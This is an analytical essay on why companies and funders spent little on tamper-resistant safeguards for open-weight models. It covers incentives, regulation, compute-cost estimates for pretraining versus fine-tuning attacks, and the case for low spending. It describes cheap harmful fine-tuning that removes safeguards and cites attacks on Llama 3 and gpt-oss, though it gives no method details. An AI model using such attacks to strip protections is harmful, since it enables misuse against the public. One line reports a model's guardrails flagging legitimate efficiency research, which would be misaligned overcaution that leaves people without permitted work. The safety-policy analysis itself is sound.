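OpenAI provides a better test, because it has released some models with public weights and others without. It tested tampering when it prepared to publish gpt-oss, so the decision to release weights evidently changed what it studied.

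But publishing weights did not lead every company to do this work. Google and Meta had been releasing open models for longer, and neither reported tests comparable to OpenAI's. Something else must have made the work less attractive to them, or made OpenAI unusually willing to do it.

### Who pays for a safeguard and who benefits

Casper and colleagues call companies' incentives to develop robust safeguards for frontier open-weight models "currently limited". They don't explain the economics, but much of it follows from the experimental results.

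The developer pays for the research and computing for durable safeguards, and may end up with a worse product, as happened with the TAR models. Honest users may also find the model harder to adapt, and adaptability is one of the main reasons to choose an open model. The safeguards benefit potential victims of misuse, most of whom are not the developer's customers.

Competition gives companies even less reason to pay for safeguards. If five companies publish equally capable models and four of them add a safeguard that works, an attacker can download the fifth model. The four companies have paid for protection, but the public is hardly any safer. A single company's safeguard does much good only if its model is much more capable than the others, or if its competitors add safeguards too.

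Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), of the Brussels research organisation Centre for Future Generations, make a similar point about release decisions in *Beyond the Binary*. They warn that one company can publish a model with very little testing even if another company would consider it too dangerous to release.

A law could remove this disadvantage by requiring every developer to bear the cost. According to Özcan and colleagues, no major jurisdiction had such a law in July 2025. The EU's new code of practice was voluntary, the United States had no enforceable rules specifically for open-weight models, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI dealt mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. Company policies did not make up for the lack of laws. Meta had released its most advanced open models that year without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework, which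 did not commit the company to publishing one.

As these conditions would suggest, developers started with safeguards that cost them little. In the 2025 survey of open-weight developers, most described some data curation and none mentioned tamper-resistant training. However, a company that cared only about protecting the public might have made the same choice, because filtering had also held up better in tests. The survey therefore can't show whether developers chose filtering because they had little incentive to do more or because it worked better.

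OpenAI's tests are harder to explain by incentives alone. The company paid specialists to make its own model more dangerous, and the results could have delayed the release. It may have wanted to protect its reputation or to have evidence ready for regulators, but that is a guess.

Casper and colleagues suggest that effective safeguards could also help open models avoid a public backlash. But all open-weight developers would share that benefit, so each has some reason to let the others pay for the safeguards. A company has a stronger incentive to fund them itself when a government threatens to restrict its releases in particular.

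### The Chinese developers in 2026

In October 2026, the Chinese government proposed limits on exporting AI technology useful for hacking. Moonshot's filtered Kimi model and DeepSeek's policy on releasing weights followed within two months, which might suggest that the threat of regulation made the companies act.

But the models had also become much better at hacking, and in October a security company reported attacks that used a DeepSeek model. A developer worried about real harm, its reputation or future regulation would have had reason to act at about the same time.

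It is unclear from the dates which of these causes mattered. Moonshot chose its training data too early to be responding to the published draft, though it may have known what was coming. DeepSeek had more than a month to respond to the draft, but by then it had also seen the hacking report and its competitors' precautions, and its policy is consistent with all three influences.

Developers outside China offer a partial comparison, because they faced the same rise in capability without the Chinese export rules. Thinking Machines, an American company, offered researchers credits to study durable safeguards. That suggests some developers would have been interested in them without the Chinese draft, although offering credits is a much smaller commitment than weakening or withholding a model. Internal records from before October would be better evidence, because they could show when Moonshot and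 DeepSeek first planned their precautions and the reasons they gave.

### What it costs to pretrain a model and to attack one

EleutherAI has given its own explanation for why filtering went unstudied for so long. In the nonprofit's blog post, O'Brien and colleagues write that the cost and effort of pretraining had kept academic and nonprofit researchers out. Their study contains enough detail to check this with a standard estimate:

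computing operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

The 6 is made up of roughly two operations per weight and token to produce a prediction, and four to work out how to improve it. For the study's models, which had 6.86 billion weights, the estimate gives:

- Pretraining: 6 × 6.86 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.26 × 10²² operations
- Tampering: 6 × 6.86 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.26 × 10¹⁹ operations

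Pretraining therefore needs about 1,800 times as many operations. To convert operations to time and then to money, we assume that each GPU performs 558 trillion operations per second, the average speed that O'Brien and colleagues measured during pretraining, and rents for $3 per hour. The rental price does not come from their study.

| | Pretraining one model | One tampering attack |
|---|---|---|
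| GPU-hours by the standard estimate | 11,300 | 6 |
| GPU-hours in the actual study | 15,632 | 34 |
| Cost of the actual hours at $3 each | About $47,000 | About $100 |
| Time for the actual hours on eight GPUs | 81 days | Just over 4 hours |

Pretraining and the attack both took longer than the standard estimate. The team saved memory during pretraining by repeating some calculations, which raised the 6 in the formula to 8.32. The attack ran for 17 hours on two GPUs of a slightly newer type and evidently used them less efficiently, so the ratio is about 460 in actual GPU-hours rather than 1,800.

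The study's budget gives a rough check on the price of $3 per GPU-hour. The team released models from four versions of the main pretraining phase, at 500 billion tokens each, and eight versions of the shorter second phase, at 50 billion each. Training them took 2.4 trillion tokens in total, or about 68,000 GPU-hours. At $3 an hour, that would cost $205,000, less than half of the $476,000 computing contract. Trial runs and idle machines might account for the rest. If the contract paid only for the released models, the price was about $7 an hour and one full run cost about $109,000.

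A fair test of filtering needs at least two training runs, one with the hazardous text and one without, which together cost between $94,000 and $219,000 before salaries. Filtering added less than 1% to the number of operations, but it occupied a cluster of 80 GPUs for about a day and a half. Anyone renting that cluster would pay for 2,880 GPU-hours, or 18% of the time needed to train one model. Part of the filtering was a keyword search that didn't need GPUs, so running it on other machines could probably reduce the bill.

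Differences in computing needs help explain who did what. A university group with eight GPUs, the number the TAR team used, could attack a finished model in an afternoon but would need more than five months to pretrain a pair of models like EleutherAI's. It could test filtering on much smaller models, as several groups did, but would not learn whether the result held for larger ones.

Anyone can now download EleutherAI's filtered models and attack them for about $100. But outsiders can test only the filters EleutherAI chose. Testing a filter for a different subject, or a better one for biology, requires pretraining another model.

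For a model that people would use, the cost far exceeds most research grants. OpenAI spent 2.1 million GPU-hours training the larger gpt-oss model, which would cost $6.3 million at the same assumed price. A matched pair would cost twice that. OpenAI was going to train the model anyway, but an outsider would have to pay the full cost.

By 2024 CSET and the AI Safety Fund were offering grants large enough to train a pair of models like EleutherAI's, so money was not an absolute barrier at the smaller scale. But applicants would also have needed people who knew how to run pretraining, and few organisations outside companies had them. Kyle O'Brien has since been building Geodesic Research, a laboratory for safety research that needs a lot of computing. He reports that the guardrails on Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, now flag some of his work on making large training runs more efficient, and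 he thinks this might affect his safety research.

Frontier labs left tamper-resistant training alone, though they could have afforded it if they had considered it useful. The TAR team did it with eight GPUs, and any frontier lab has far more.

### What the funders preferred

Open Philanthropy said it preferred work on misalignment, though it acknowledged in its 2025 call that the danger was speculative. It also warned applicants that it might ask them to connect their proposals to its concerns about misalignment, which would have been awkward for those who wanted to prevent misuse of open-weight models.

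That probably reduced the money available, but it is unclear by how much. Open Philanthropy still listed unlearning among its research areas. It has a separate programme for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, so it may have considered biological misuse a problem for that programme. It also described the 2025 call as partly an experiment to gauge demand for funding. If few researchers wanted to work on durable safeguards, a funder's list could be a result of their lack of interest as well as a cause of it.

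The AI Safety Fund explicitly asked for work on tamper-resistant models, but none of the projects it announced had that subject in its title. A preference for research on misalignment doesn't easily explain this, because the fund also had a call for biosecurity proposals and chose several projects on misuse.

Funders' priorities also explain little about the frontier labs, because the labs pay for their own research. At most, those priorities explain why universities and nonprofits did not do more.

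### Whether failure put researchers off

After the retests of 2024, anyone proposing a new defence could expect another team to break it. Casper and colleagues say research on these safeguards may be a high-risk investment with limited reward, because any safeguard will resist only a certain amount of tampering. Researchers can also face legal trouble. Some major open-weight developers restrict good-faith safety testing through their terms or technical means, and do not consistently promise to protect testers from legal action.

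This doesn't seem to have discouraged academics from designing new defences after 2024. The same review lists well over a dozen papers on tamper-resistance and unlearning methods dated 2025, although some appeared in draft earlier, as the TAR paper did. A new defence can earn its designers a publication even if another team later breaks it.

There is better evidence that failures changed the direction of the research. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the field had struggled partly because it focused on altering finished models, and they describe their study as a shift to pretraining.

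A company has more to lose than an academic from a defence that fails. An academic can publish a method that works for 500 steps and describe its limits. A company that advertises a protected model may be embarrassed when someone removes the protection a week later, and it may already have made the model worse to add that protection. This could well have discouraged the labs, though none has said so.

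### What the labs may have kept private

Companies don't publish everything they do. According to EleutherAI's blog post, a company might keep quiet about pretraining because competitors could learn from the details and copyright holders could use them in court. Several companies have mentioned filtering without giving details, so they have probably done more of it than they have described.

Those reasons apply less to tamper-resistant training, which a developer can do on a finished model without revealing where the original text came from. A developer would also struggle to hide a successful method in an open-weight model, because people often fine-tune popular models and would notice if one resisted. The published attacks on Llama 3 and gpt-oss met no such resistance.

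A lab could still have tried tamper-resistant training privately and given up, or developed a method for a model it never released. Outsiders couldn't tell either case apart from one where the lab did nothing. But a lab probably couldn't hide a strong, general protection in the widely used open models.

### The case for spending little

Perhaps the low investment was right. One can argue that open-weight models may add little danger, that attackers can remove any safeguard, and that the money would do more good elsewhere.

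There is dispute over how much more harm people can do with an open-weight model than with closed models, search engines and other tools. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the amount is unclear, citing a 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues. OpenAI concluded that even a maliciously trained gpt-oss would not add much to what existing open models could do in biology. If the additional harm is small, even a perfect safeguard would prevent little harm.

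Özcan and colleagues accepted that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but denied that this showed the models were safe. Since nobody can reverse a release and research on safeguards takes years, waiting for proof of harm could mean starting the research too late.

The evidence is already strong for at least one kind of harm. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. That doesn't settle the dispute about biological weapons, which could cause much greater harm but for which there is much weaker evidence.

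The argument that every safeguard eventually fails also has merit, because a safeguard that only makes an attacker rent a GPU for longer is worth little. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can run 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run more. Their own 10,000-step attack would cost only about $100 at the price assumed above.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that data may be the real obstacle. They estimate that a collection of hazardous papers like the one they used could cost hundreds of times as much to assemble as the attack itself. An attacker with a state laboratory could probably assemble one, but many others could not. They admit that nobody yet understands how the effort put into the collection affects the attack's success, so the value of this barrier is unproven.

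The remaining argument is that defences outside the model are more reliable. A company that screens orders for synthetic DNA can stop a dangerous order whichever model the customer used. An organisation that fixes a flaw in its software is protected against attacks on that flaw by open models, closed models and human hackers. These measures can still work when an attacker downloads the least protected model.

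Research on the scale of EleutherAI's pretraining would hardly reduce the money available for larger public defences. The computing contract for that pretraining was worth about 1% of what Open Philanthropy expected to spend through its 2025 call. Defences outside the model leave gaps. DNA screening can't stop someone from making abusive images, and many organisations take a long time to repair their software. Özcan and colleagues recommend investing in both technical safeguards and public preparedness.

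The argument for low spending therefore applies more strongly to using existing methods of tamper-resistant training than to researching better ones. A developer that had used TAR in 2024 would have given up much of its model's usefulness for a protection that outsiders soon broke. A funder that paid for further experiments would have risked far less, and even from a negative result, developers could have learned not to rely on such a safeguard when deciding whether to publish a more dangerous model.
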